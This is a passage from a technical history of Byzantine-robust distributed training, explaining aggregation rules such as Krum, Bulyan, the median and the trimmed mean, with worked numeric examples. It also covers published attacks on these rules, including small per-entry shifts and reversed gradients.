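of that center. If 70% of the batch averages are within r of the true gradient, the result is within 3.5r of it, wherever the other 30% are. The formula does not contain d. Because the result only has to be near the true gradient, not in the convex hull of the honest ones, the number of workers needed no longer grows with the number of parameters.

The dimension does affect the accuracy. Leaving out constants, the error in the parameters falls to about

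√(df/(ns))

for f ≥ 1, after a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of ns. Without faults, the best possible error is √(d/(ns)), so the faults increase it by a factor of √f. With 100 parameters and 100 workers that hold 10,000 samples each, the fault-free error is about 0.01, and 25 faulty workers raise it to about 0.05. Chen and colleagues suspected that a better algorithm or proof could remove this factor.

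Their result requires a strongly convex loss, and each batch of workers must hold more samples than the model has parameters. A deep network usually fails the first requirement and may fail the second.

Chen and colleagues also assume that faulty workers cannot change the data they store. Faulty workers know all the data in the system and can lie about their own. Because the set of faulty workers may change from round to round, every worker could be faulty at some point in a long run. If each could permanently corrupt its data while faulty, no clean data would be left, even with only f faulty workers in any one round. The method still works if no more than f different workers have their data corrupted over the whole run.

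### The median and the trimmed mean

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, asked how small the error can be. Robustness alone is easy to achieve, they note, since a server that always outputs zero is immune to false messages but learns nothing. For strongly convex losses, they showed that no algorithm can guarantee an error below

(1/√s) × (f/n + 1/√n),

leaving out constants, logarithms and the dependence on d. The first factor is the noise in one worker's gradient. Inside the brackets, f/n is the bias that faulty workers can cause and 1/√n is the noise that remains after averaging.

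Their own rules take either the median or the trimmed mean of each gradient entry separately. The trimmed mean matches the lower bound. The median has an additional error of 1/s, which is unimportant if each worker has at least about as many samples as there are workers. The error of Byzantine gradient descent has a √(f/n) term instead of f/n, and √(f/n) is much larger when few workers are faulty. The table assumes 10,000 workers with 10,000 samples each, and 100 of the workers are faulty.

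| Method | Error, without constants and d |
|---|---|
| Lower limit for any algorithm | 0.0002 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.0002 |
| Median | 0.0003 |
| Byzantine gradient descent | 0.0011 |

Yin and colleagues also object that Byzantine gradient descent fails if every batch contains a faulty worker. That is true, but it would take k faulty workers, one in each batch, and the rule for choosing k rules this out as long as the server's estimate of f is correct.

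The better rates depend on further assumptions. The trimmed mean needs gradient entries that rarely take extreme values, and the median needs entries whose distribution is not too skewed. The dependence on d, which these rates omit, is also a weakness. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) describes both rules as simple and fast but not optimal in high dimensions.

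### Consensus and robust statistics

These papers draw on two older fields in different proportions. Su and Vaidya's 2015 reports belong to the consensus tradition. They use Byzantine broadcast and agreement protocols as components, inherit the limit n > 3f, and prove impossibility by describing two situations that the honest agents cannot distinguish. Gupta and Vaidya's proof uses a similar argument.

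The 2017 and 2018 papers take the Byzantine fault model from distributed computing, including the fixed limit on the number of faulty workers, but they don't need agreement protocols because they assume a trusted server. Su co-wrote the 2017 paper, but it cites none of her work with Vaidya. The only works it cites on distributed computing with faulty machines are a textbook by Nancy Lynch and the preprint by Blanchard and colleagues.

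Chen and colleagues base their aggregation rules on robust statistics, the study of estimates that remain accurate when some data are wrong. They cite a 1991 result by Lopuhaä and Rousseeuw that about half the points must be corrupted before the geometric median can move arbitrarily far. An older method, median of means, averages the data within batches and takes the median of those averages. Yin and colleagues trace it to work by Nemirovskii and others in 1983, the year Dolev and colleagues presented approximate agreement.

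Statistics also supplied the measure of success, which is error as a function of the amount of data, and methods for proving that no algorithm can do better. Yin and colleagues mention Su and Vaidya's work but set it aside because it optimizes fixed functions and gives no statistical error rates. The statistical approach to distributed learning also predates the Illinois reports. Feng, Xu and Mannor used the median of means in 2014, with each worker sending the server a single final estimate.

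The trimmed mean has roots in both fields, but for different reasons. In approximate agreement and in Su and Vaidya's algorithms, trimming keeps the result within the range of the honest values, whatever those values are. In Yin and colleagues' analysis, trimming keeps the result close to the true gradient with high probability, because the honest values cluster around it. This statistical guarantee is more useful for training, but it does not apply if honest workers draw their data from different distributions.

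Later progress on high-dimensional models also came from statistics. In 2016 two groups published efficient methods for estimating a high-dimensional mean from partly corrupted data, but Chen and colleagues found it unclear how to apply them to gradient descent. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) proposes high-dimensional estimators for gradient descent, assuming only a limit on how much the gradients vary in any direction. Under that assumption, the error that faulty workers cause in the entry-by-entry median or trimmed mean can be √d times the optimal error for a model with d parameters, or 1,000 times for a million parameters. The new estimators avoid this factor.

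## Krum and the group at Lausanne, 2017–2020

The statistical papers of 2017 and 2018 used little from distributed computing beyond the fault model. Peva Blanchard, El Mahdi El Mhamdi, Rachid Guerraoui and Julien Stainer, at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), approached the same problem from within distributed computing. They released a preprint in March 2017. *Brief Announcement* presented the result at the Symposium on Principles of Distributed Computing in July, and the full paper appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in December. The group named its aggregation rule Krum, after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine Empire.

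### Why the older methods did not fit

The group first considered state machine replication, the standard way to mask faults in distributed computing. They rejected it for the workers because repeating one computation on every machine defeats the purpose of distributing it. If the workers instead agreed only on an update, their agreement would not show that the update was correct.

*AGGREGATHOR*, a 2019 paper by Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues at the same laboratory, restated the case in terms of wasted computation. Workers that draw different samples get different gradients, so agreeing on one gradient discards the work behind the rest, which with seven workers is six-sevenths of the computation.

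The difficulty comes from random sampling. In *Introduction to Robust Machine-Learning* (2023), a tutorial from the Lausanne laboratory, Pinot and Gupta point out that if all the workers compute the gradient over the same full dataset, the honest ones return identical answers and a majority vote is enough.

Blanchard and colleagues also rejected agreement on vectors. They wrote that the existing protocols need at least f + 1 honest workers to propose the same vector, which would require a lot of repeated work. They added that each worker's computation grows like n<sup>d</sup>, when the largest models already had 160 billion parameters. The objection about computation is stronger, because the vector protocols described earlier do not need identical inputs. However, those protocols need more workers than the model has parameters, which is an equally strong reason to reject them.

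They were more favorable to Su and Vaidya, calling the work on trimmed slopes an important step, though it covered only models with a single parameter. Su and Vaidya had also published a method for several dimensions, in which agents identify the true state of the world from a finite list of possibilities. Because model parameters vary continuously, that method does not carry over to gradient descent.

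### No weighted sum survives one Byzantine worker

Most training systems averaged the gradients or used a close variant. Blanchard and colleagues proved that every rule of this kind fails. Suppose the server computes

F = λ<sub>1</sub>V<sub>1</sub> + λ<sub>2</sub>V<sub>2</sub> + … + λ<sub>n</sub>V<sub>n</sub>,

where the weights λ<sub>i</sub> are fixed and none of them is zero. Let worker n be Byzantine, and let U be any vector it wants the server to use. It sends

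V<sub>n</sub> = (U − λ<sub>1</sub>V<sub>1</sub> − … − λ<sub>n−1</sub>V<sub>n−1</sub>) / λ<sub>n</sub>.

Everything except U cancels in the sum, so F = U.

In the example of seven reports, the five honest numbers add up to 5.1. Suppose one faulty worker sends 50 and the other sends whatever number makes the average −1. The seven numbers must then add up to −7, so the second faulty worker sends −7 − 5.1 − 50 = −62.1. The server could prevent this by giving that worker a weight of zero, but it would first have to identify the worker as faulty.

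The proof assumes that a Byzantine worker sees the other workers' reports. A worker without this knowledge could not steer the sum to an exact target, but it could still ruin the sum by sending a very large vector.

### From the closest report to Krum

Instead of mixing the reports, the server could pick the one with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others, since a report close to all the others should be close to the honest ones. This method tolerates at most one Byzantine worker.

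The sum of squared distances to a set of points is smallest at their mean. One faulty worker can therefore move the mean away from the honest numbers while a second reports the new mean. If the first sends 50 in the example, the second sends 9.18, because the mean of the five honest numbers, 50 and 9.18 is 9.18. The server picks 9.18, which is nine times the honest average. If the first had sent 1,000, the second could have sent 167.5 and been picked.

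Another option is to examine every group of n − f reports and keep the one with the smallest diameter, which is the distance between its two most distant members. Vectors far from the rest cannot influence this choice. But seven workers with two faults give 21 groups, and the number becomes unmanageable in larger systems.

Krum combines the two ideas by measuring how close each report is to its nearest neighbors only:

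1. For each report V<sub>i</sub>, the server computes the squared distance to every other report.
2. It adds up the n − f − 2 smallest of these distances. The sum is the score of worker i.
3. It uses the report with the lowest score as the gradient. If several tie, it takes the worker with the lowest number.

With seven workers and two faults, each score covers three neighbors.

| Report | Nearest three | Squared distances | Score |
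|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 | 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 1.0, 0.6, 1.2 | 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 1.0 | 0.9, 1.2, 1.4 | 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.16 | 0.21 |
| 1.2 | 1.0, 1.4, 0.9 | 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 1.4 | 1.2, 1.0, 0.9 | 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 50 (both) | 50, 1.4, 1.2 | 0 + 2,361.96 + 2,381.44 | 4,743.40 |

Krum returns 1.2. The two faulty workers sent identical values, so the distance between them is zero, but each one's score also includes the distances to two more neighbors, which are honest values far away. Krum's result is 0.18 from the honest average of 1.02, while the plain average is 13.99 from it.

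Faulty workers can still influence the result by sending values closer to the honest ones. If both send 1.5, the highest honest report, 1.4, gains two close neighbors, its score drops to 0.06, and Krum picks it. Later attacks on Krum exploit this kind of influence.

With n workers and d parameters, the server's work grows as n²d, so it increases linearly with the number of parameters rather than exponentially. For 100 workers and a million parameters, the server computes 4,950 pairwise distances per round, which requires about five billion squared differences.

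### (α, f)-Byzantine resilience

Blanchard and colleagues then had to define what a good rule should achieve. The generals problem requires honest machines to agree, and the convex-hull condition keeps the result among the honest inputs. The definition they chose refers instead to the true gradient g, which no machine in the system has.

Suppose the honest reports are independent random vectors, all drawn from the distribution of one gradient estimator G whose average is g. The f Byzantine vectors can be anything and may depend on the honest ones. For an angle α of at least 0° and less than 90°, a rule F is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient if it meets two conditions wherever the Byzantine workers stand in the list:

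- **Direction.** ⟨E F, g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α)·‖g‖² > 0, where E is the average over the honest workers' random samples and ⟨·,·⟩ is the scalar product.
- **Size.** For r = 2, 3 and 4, the average of ‖F‖<sup>r</sup> is at most a fixed combination of products of the honest estimator's own moments E‖G‖<sup>s</sup>, with the powers s in each product adding up to r.

The direction condition means that the result points, on average, roughly the same way as the gradient g, so that a small step against it reduces the loss. A rule can meet this condition by keeping its average result within a distance ρ of g, where ρ is less than the length of g and sin α = ρ/‖g‖. For example, if g has length 10 and ρ is 5, α is 30°. The average result then deviates from the direction of g by at most 30°, and its component in that direction is at least half the length of g.

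The size condition excludes rules that are right on average but occasionally produce enormous steps. Proofs about gradient descent already rely on limits on the size of honest gradients, and this condition extends those limits to the rule's output.

Krum meets both conditions if 2f + 2 < n and the honest gradients are accurate enough. The proof is fairly easy when Krum picks an honest report, since that report is an ordinary gradient estimate. It is harder when Krum picks a Byzantine report, which could in principle be any vector.

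The proof relies on a Byzantine winner having a score no higher than any honest worker's. An honest worker has n − f − 2 neighbors, which leaves f + 1 other workers outside its neighborhood. At most f of those are Byzantine, so at least one is honest, and every Byzantine neighbor is at least as close as that one. Distances between honest workers therefore bound every honest score, and so the winner's score.

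The winner must also have honest neighbors, or its low score would not show that it is close to the honest reports. With seven workers and two faults, a faulty report has three neighbors, at most one of which is the other faulty report, so to score low it must be close to at least two honest reports.

Blanchard and colleagues left open whether 2f + 2 < n was the best possible limit. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) showed that a slight change to Krum raises its tolerance to any f below n/2, which for seven workers means three faults instead of two.

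### How accurate the honest gradients must be

The accuracy requirement is harder to meet than the limit on f. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise per gradient entry, so that √d·σ is the typical length of the total error in an honest gradient. The theorem requires

η(n, f)·√d·σ < ‖g‖,

where

η(n, f) = √( 2·[ n − f + ( f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1) ) / (n − 2f − 2) ] ).

For n = 7 and f = 2, the fraction is (6 + 16)/1 = 22 and the bracket is 5 + 22 = 27, so η = √(2 × 27) = √54, or about 7.35. The total noise must therefore stay below 1/7.35, or about 14%, of the gradient's length, and the limit is stricter for larger systems.

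| Workers | Faults | η | Highest noise, as a share of the gradient's length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 7.35 | 13.6% |
| 20 | 6 | 14.4 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 10 | 20.8 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 33 | 69.0 | 1.4% |

Adding workers compensates for noisy gradients under plain averaging, but under Krum it tightens the requirement on each worker if the share of faulty workers stays the same. The group named the size of η as an open problem.

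The seven reports do not meet the condition, because the honest numbers have a standard deviation of about 0.30, or 30% of their average. Krum's answer of 1.2 is reasonable, but the theorem does not guarantee it. The workers could meet the condition with larger mini-batches, because noise falls with the square root of the batch size. Here, each worker would need about five times as much data per round.

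The requirement is much harder to meet for large models. In the earlier example of a million entries, each with a standard deviation of 0.01, the total noise was 10. With seven workers and two faults, the true gradient would have to be longer than 73. If its length were 5, each worker would need a mini-batch more than 200 times as large.

The laboratory later checked the condition in practice for Multi-Krum, a variant that averages several reports (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019, *Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning*). With a batch size of 100 and one Byzantine worker, the gradients were too noisy to meet it. A rule can still work when its sufficient condition fails, but the proof did not guarantee that Multi-Krum would work in that experiment.

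### Convergence to a nearly flat region

The convergence theorem does not require a convex loss, so it applies to more models than the results for Byzantine gradient descent or the trimmed mean. It assumes that the loss is smooth, that the steps shrink at a suitable rate, and that far from the origin the gradient points roughly outward, which keeps the parameters bounded. If the noise condition also holds everywhere, the gradient at the model's parameters tends to zero.

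But the noise condition cannot hold everywhere. Near a minimum the true gradient shrinks toward zero, while the noise from random sampling usually does not. Blanchard and colleagues therefore interpret the theorem more modestly. The model reaches a region where

‖g‖ ≤ η(n, f)·√d·σ,

which they describe as "almost flat". Inside that region, the Byzantine workers can hide in the noise and influence where the model goes.

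When η is large, a region that counts as "almost flat" can still have a sizable gradient. In the running example, the limit is 7.35 × 0.30, or about 2.2. The gradient is only about 1.02, so the model already counts as having reached an almost flat region, although every honest worker's gradient would still lower the parameter. A flat region may also surround a poor local minimum or a saddle point, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Ordinary gradient descent on a nonconvex loss has the same limitation, but without an adversary choosing among the flat regions.

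Reducing the noise shrinks the region. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2020), in *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Learning*, proved that it helps if the workers compute the momentum before the server aggregates. With a rule like Krum, this lowers the ratio of noise to gradient length in the vectors being aggregated, whereas with a linear rule such as the average, it makes no difference whether the workers or the server compute the momentum.

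According to Pinot and Gupta, if each worker keeps a share β of its old momentum in each round, the squared differences between honest workers' vectors shrink roughly in proportion to 1 − β. With β = 0.99, the vectors would be about ten times closer together than without momentum. For workers with the same data and a suitable loss, they report that a robust rule without momentum leaves an error that more training does not remove. With a well-chosen β, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/T over T rounds. Part of the advantage Byzantine workers gained from noise therefore arose because the server processed each round without using information from earlier ones.

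### Experiments and reviewers' objections

In one test, described in the group's patent application, *Byzantine Tolerant Gradient Descent For Distributed Machine Learning With Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2020), they trained a small neural network to recognize spam, using 20 workers with mini-batches of three examples. A third of the workers sent random vectors with a standard deviation of 200. Averaging made no progress, while Krum learned as if all the workers were honest. When all of them were honest, averaging learned faster than Krum.

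A harder test used workers that the group called omniscient, which computed an accurate gradient from the whole dataset and sent its opposite, scaled to a large length. They made up 45% of the workers in two tasks, spam filtering and MNIST digit recognition. With mini-batches of at least 20 examples, Krum under attack was as accurate after 500 rounds as averaging was without an attack. If this test also used 20 workers, nine were Byzantine, so 2f + 2 equals n and the result lies just outside the range that the theorem covers.

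When there is no attack, Krum learns slowly because it uses only one worker's gradient per round. Multi-Krum computes the same scores but averages the m best reports. In the example, Multi-Krum with m = 5 selects the five honest reports and returns 1.02. With m = n − f and a third of the workers Byzantine, Multi-Krum learned to filter spam as efficiently as averaging did with no Byzantine workers. The group also tried a rule that averages all the reports with probability 1/t in round t and otherwise uses Krum. This rule speeds up early learning by averaging often, then relies mostly on Krum in later rounds.

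The NeurIPS reviewers of the paper by Blanchard and colleagues liked the theory more than the evidence. One pointed out that both datasets fit on a single machine, that 500 rounds is an early stage of training, and that an operator who sets m to n − f must know the number of adversaries. Another, who kept a negative vote, considered a failure rate of one-third extremely high and saw no case in which a practitioner would accept Krum's lower accuracy in training without attacks.

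The second objection is fair for a company's own cluster, where few machines fail and nobody expects a third of them to send false results. It is weaker when there is an attacker, since a single Byzantine worker can defeat averaging. Multi-Krum also removes much of the drawback that the reviewer had in mind, and it became the more popular version in practice. Flower is a software framework for training on data that stays with its owners, and its *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.krum* implements Krum as a special case of Multi-Krum.

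The theory of Multi-Krum took longer to settle. The 2017 preprint proved a result, for large n, about a slower version that runs Krum m times and removes the winner each time. It left open the version that computes the scores once. Damaskinos and colleagues claimed in 2019 to have proved resilience for this version, for any m up to n − f − 2. But Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, write that Multi-Krum had no theoretical guarantees until their own proof. El Mhamdi is an author of both papers. The claims conflict unless the later one refers only to its own measure of robustness, which compares the rule's error with the spread of the honest vectors. By that measure, the guarantees for Multi-Krum are never worse than those for Krum, and better in realistic cases.

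### The price of robust aggregation

Krum's guarantee depends on the assumptions set out earlier: a reliable server, synchronous rounds, and honest gradients drawn independently from one distribution. The server must also be given an upper limit f on the number of Byzantine workers, because f determines how many neighbors it counts.

AggregaThor, which Damaskinos and colleagues built in 2019, keeps the trusted server. They built it mainly to measure the overhead of robust rules in TensorFlow, Google's widely used machine-learning software. They first had to fix a security flaw that no aggregation rule could address. TensorFlow let any machine in a cluster run operations on any other, so a Byzantine worker could overwrite the model. They changed the software so that the server ignores such requests.

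They tested two levels of protection, which they call weak and strong resilience. Weak resilience means convergence to a flat region, and Multi-Krum provides it. Strong resilience also requires every entry of the result to lie within about 1/√d of the same entry in some honest gradient, which leaves an attacker less room to shift the result in models with many parameters. For strong resilience they used Bulyan, which applies Multi-Krum repeatedly and then, in each entry, averages the values closest to the median. Bulyan needs n ≥ 4f + 3, whereas Multi-Krum needs n ≥ 2f + 3.

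The main test used 19 workers and an image classifier with 1.75 million parameters, with the system set to tolerate up to four Byzantine workers (f = 4). It included no attacks, so the results show only the overhead of this protection.

| Aggregation | Time to half of TensorFlow's final accuracy | Share of run time spent on aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard TensorFlow | 3 min 9 s | – |
| Multi-Krum | about 3 min 45 s (19% slower) | 27% |
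| Bulyan | about 4 min 30 s (43% slower) | 52% |

AggregaThor was 7% slower than TensorFlow even with plain averaging, so the robust rules account for only part of its slowdown. Damaskinos and colleagues expected the relative slowdown to be smaller for larger models, whose gradients take longer to compute. When one worker sent corrupted data, standard TensorFlow diverged, while AggregaThor trained about as well as TensorFlow had without the corruption.

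They also used Byzantine tolerance to handle lost network packets. Reliable protocols resend lost packets and slow down when losses are frequent. With a robust rule, the server can instead use a faster, unreliable protocol, fill the gaps with random numbers, and treat the damaged gradient as a Byzantine one. On a network that dropped 10% of packets, a run that used the unreliable protocol for eight of its 19 workers reached 30% accuracy more than six times as fast as TensorFlow with a reliable protocol. Multi-Krum tolerates at most eight Byzantine workers out of 19, so the run could not also have tolerated a malicious worker.

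### Replicated servers and late messages

The trusted server remained a single point of failure. The group had suggested since 2017 that state machine replication could protect it. Damaskinos and colleagues sketched a scheme in which several servers would each compute the update and a worker would accept the model that two-thirds of them sent.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues turned against this idea later in 2019. Replicated servers must agree on the order of all updates, so they frequently exchange gradients and models that can each take up several hundred megabytes. The group considered this impractical because network speed already limits distributed training. They also argued that the method solves a harder problem than necessary, because training needs a good final model but does not require the servers to hold identical copies along the way.

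Their system, ByzSGD, therefore lets the servers' models drift apart a little. Workers send gradients to all the servers, and the servers send their models to all the workers. For some time each server updates its own model without communicating with the others. The servers then exchange models and use a median to bring the honest copies closer together. This is a new use of approximate agreement, which is applied to the servers' models instead of the workers' reports. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite a 2015 paper by Zhang and others, probably the one on elastic averaging, as a precedent for letting copies differ.

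ByzSGD also drops the assumption of synchronous rounds. As in asynchronous approximate agreement, a machine continues without waiting for all the others. The system needs at least 3f + 1 workers to tolerate f faulty workers, and 3f + 2 servers to tolerate f faulty servers. With seven workers, two of them faulty, a server continues once it has five gradients. With five servers, one of them faulty, a machine continues once it has four models. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe tolerating one-third of workers and one-third of servers as optimal for an asynchronous system, so giving up the time limit on messages means tolerating a smaller share of faulty workers than Krum did.

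ByzSGD combines gradients by finding the group of n − f gradients with the smallest diameter and averaging it, an idea that Blanchard and colleagues had dismissed as too slow. On the seven reports, this group is the five honest ones, and their average is exactly 1.02. The noise condition is also much looser than Krum's. It requires 2f/(n − f) times the noise to be smaller than the gradient's length by some fixed margin. With seven workers and two faults, the noise may be up to about 125% of the gradient's length, compared with 14% for Krum. But searching through the groups becomes unmanageable when both n and f are large.

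ByzSGD had a convergence overhead of about 32% compared with standard TensorFlow. Its throughput overhead was 24% to 176% in the synchronous version and 28% to 220% in the asynchronous one. Unlike AggregaThor's, these figures include the overhead of not trusting the server.

Even this design keeps several of the original conditions. Messages between honest servers must eventually get through, and each machine must be able to verify who sent a message, so that one attacker cannot pose as several. The operator has to set f in advance, now separately for workers and servers. The honest workers must draw their data from the same distribution, because the proof treats differences between their gradients as noise around a shared true gradient.

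## Small lies that pass the aggregation rules, 2018–2021

In early tests of Krum and similar rules, faulty workers sent random vectors or reversed gradients of enormous length. Such vectors lie far from the honest ones, so a robust rule ignores them. Between 2018 and 2021, several groups showed that faulty workers can do more harm by sending vectors close to the honest ones.

In the example of seven workers, suppose both faulty workers send 0.75 instead of 50. This number is inside the honest range of 0.6 to 1.4 and closer to the honest average of 1.02 than two of the honest reports are. It would be harmless in approximate agreement, where any output within the honest range is valid, but training needs a result close to the honest average.

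| Rule | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.94 | 0.08 |
| Median | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.88 | 0.14 |
| Krum | 0.75 | 0.27 |

The plain average does best because it keeps the high honest reports, 1.2 and 1.4, which partly balance the false ones. The trimmed mean drops both as the two largest values. It also drops the two smallest, 0.6 and one of the false reports, so the remaining 0.75 has a weight of one-third instead of one-seventh. Krum picks a report with close neighbors. The two false reports are identical, and each has two honest neighbors only 0.15 away, so they get the lowest score. Robust rules discard some honest information to remove extreme values, and here they do so without removing the lie.

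The value 0.75 does not look suspicious, because it is less than one standard deviation below the honest average. One such round does little damage, since all four results still have the right sign, but the harm builds up with repetition. Over 100 rounds, random errors with a standard deviation of 0.30 largely cancel and add up to about 3, whereas an error of −0.27 in every round adds up to −27.

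### The room that high dimension leaves

The more parameters a model has, the more a faulty worker can alter its gradient without the aggregation rule rejecting it. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) pointed out in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* that the distance between two vectors does not show whether they differ slightly in every entry or greatly in one.

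In the earlier example of a million gradient entries, each with noise of 0.01, an honest gradient is about 10 away from the true one and about 14 away from another honest gradient. A false vector that equals the honest average except for an error of 10 in one entry is also about 14 away from each honest gradient. Distance alone therefore does not distinguish it from an honest gradient, even though the error in that entry is 1,000 times the usual noise. In general, the largest error that can be hidden in a single entry this way grows with √d.

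This does not contradict the convergence proofs for Krum. The model still converges, but the large error can first push it into a region that contains only poor solutions. El Mhamdi and colleagues tested this on the handwritten digits of MNIST, with 30 honest and 27 faulty workers. The attack lasted only 50 rounds, but 950 rounds later the models had still not recovered, whether they were trained with Krum or with a rule that picks the gradient with the smallest total distance to the others. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, with 18 of 39 workers faulty throughout, Krum lost 33% of its accuracy and the other rule produced no useful model. Averaging the tightest group of n − f gradients withstood the attack, but finding that group is feasible only with few workers.

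Their own rule, Bulyan, adds a check of each entry. Its name comes from a Byzantine general who betrayed the empire. It has two steps:

1. The server applies Krum or a similar rule, moves the chosen vector to a selection, and repeats this on the remaining vectors until the selection contains n − 2f of them.
2. For each entry, it takes the median of the selected values and averages the n − 4f values closest to that median.

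Bulyan requires n ≥ 4f + 3, so the selection has at least 2f + 3 vectors, and most of them are honest even if all f false vectors are selected. The median of each entry is therefore within the range of the honest values. A false value survives the second step only if it is closer to the median than 2f other values, of which at least f + 1 are honest. The single entry that was off by 10 would not survive. However, Bulyan tolerates only one fault with seven workers and needs eleven to tolerate two.

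In a test with nine faulty workers out of 39, Bulyan was as accurate as averaging only the honest gradients. On MNIST, Krum failed with a step size of 1 and survived with 0.2, but then learned slowly. Bulyan also slows training when nobody attacks, especially if the workers use small batches. *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2019) reduced this slowdown with a variant that learns at (n − f)/n of the speed of averaging, or about 77% with nine faults among 39 workers.

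Bulyan limits the error in each entry to about the noise in an honest worker's entry, which is 0.01 in the example. But errors of 0.01 in each of a million entries form a vector of length 10, and Bulyan does not rule that out.

### A small shift in every entry

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, exploited the small deviations that the aggregation rules still allow. Their faulty workers all send the same vector, which differs from the honest average by about one standard deviation in every entry. Many honest values are further from the average than that, so trimming removes them and keeps the false ones. Krum may also select the false vector. When vectors have many entries, even the best honest one is far from the average in some of them, while the false vector is moderately close in all of them and so may have the smallest distances to the other vectors overall.

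The faulty workers do not need to see the honest gradients. If all workers sample from the same data, the faulty ones can estimate the average and spread of the honest gradients from their own samples. Blanchard and colleagues had assumed that faulty workers know everything, so this attack succeeds with less knowledge than their theory allowed.

Baruch and colleagues first measured how much harm such a shift can do if every worker applies it. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 59.6% to 28.4% with a shift of half a standard deviation, and to 20.9% with a full one. On the easier MNIST task, a full standard deviation reduced accuracy only from 96.1% to 82.4%. They then let 20% of 51 workers shift their values by one standard deviation on CIFAR-10:

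| Rule | Relative loss of accuracy | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 66% | 20% |

The rules rank in nearly the same order as in the example of seven reports. Averaging dilutes the shift because four-fifths of the workers do not apply it. Bulyan does worse than the trimmed mean because its first step can concentrate the false vectors. If 12 of 51 workers are faulty, the most Bulyan allows, and the first step selects all 12 of their vectors among the 27 it keeps, the false share rises from 24% to 44%. Against Krum, 5% of the workers were enough to reduce accuracy by a third.

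Averaging is still not a usable defense, since one worker can ruin the average by sending an enormous vector. The network was also small and reached only 59.6% accuracy without an attack, so the exact drops under attack may not carry over to better models.

### Reversing the update

A biased result is worse when the true gradient is small. Suppose the model in the example has moved closer to its minimum, so that every honest report is 0.9 lower. The honest workers report −0.3, 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, with an average of 0.12, and the faulty ones send −0.15. Each rule's error is the same as before, but the trimmed mean is now −0.02 and Krum returns −0.15. Both results move the parameter away from the minimum. The median is 0, so the parameter doesn't change. Only the plain average, 0.04, has the right sign.

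Xie, Koyejo and Gupta studied this effect in *Fall of Empires* (2019). A small step reduces the loss only if the update rule's result has a positive inner product with the true gradient, that is, if the two vectors point less than 90° apart. Limiting the distance between them does not guarantee this when the gradient is shorter than the limit.

Xie and colleagues proved that an attacker can make the inner product negative under the entry-by-entry median if n = 2f + 1 and every entry of the true gradient is smaller than σ/√(n − f − 1), where σ is the noise in one entry. With 12 faulty workers out of 25, this threshold is 29% of the noise. The gradient falls below it as training nears a minimum.

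They tested both rules on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, 12 of them faulty when testing the median and 11 when testing Krum. The faulty workers all sent the average of the honest gradients with its sign reversed and its length changed. Long reversed vectors defeated the median because they push it to the edge of the honest values. Krum filtered out long vectors but failed against short ones, which lie close to the honest gradients. The original tests of Krum used only long vectors, so they did not reveal this weakness.

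Xie and colleagues therefore proposed defining Byzantine tolerance by the sign of the inner product. Their criticism applies more to the median's guarantees than to Krum's, because Krum's guarantee, (α, f)-Byzantine resilience, already includes a condition on direction. But they also note that Krum's proof no longer ensures this condition near a minimum. In their experiments almost half the workers are faulty, which is close to the worst case.

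### Why a rule needs memory

All these rules treat each round separately. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that every rule of this kind leaves a lasting error on at least one problem. Their proof, like the one about three generals, describes two situations that look the same but require different answers.

Suppose 100 workers train a model with one parameter, x. In the first situation, all of them are honest. Each normally reports a gradient of x, but 4% of the time its sample is unusual and it reports x − 5. The true gradient is the average, x − 0.2, so the best value of x is 0.2.

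In the second situation, the honest workers always report x, and the best value is 0. Up to 24 workers are faulty. In each round, they pick a random number of themselves to report x − 5, using the same distribution as in the first situation. In both situations, the server typically receives about 96 reports of x and four of x − 5. If it looks only at the collection of reports, it must choose the same parameter in both, so it is wrong in at least one.

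A server that tracks each worker over many rounds can tell the two situations apart and identify the faulty workers. In the first situation, every worker occasionally reports x − 5, whereas in the second, the same 24 workers send all such reports.

The theorem covers every method whose result stays the same if someone shuffles the workers' names separately in each round. Krum, Bulyan, the median and the trimmed mean are all such methods. For strongly convex losses with curvature μ, the remaining error in the loss is at least proportional to

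(f/n) × σ²/μ,

where σ² now stands for the variance of a whole honest gradient. More rounds do not reduce it, although the number of workers must grow slowly with the number of rounds for the proof to apply. Karimireddy and colleagues sometimes write that such methods "diverge", but the theorem itself establishes a permanent error, which becomes large when the loss is nearly flat. It also concerns a specially constructed problem. Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Muon*, make the same distinction and do not take the result to mean that every memoryless method fails on every problem.

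Memory helps only if the faulty workers stay the same. If a different group could be faulty in each round, the senders' names would carry no information and the limit would apply to every algorithm. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore assume a fixed faulty set. This is a stronger assumption than in Byzantine gradient descent or the synchronous algorithm of Dolev and colleagues, which both allow the set to change. They also need to stop participants from returning under new names, and suggest registering all participants in advance.

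### Worker momentum

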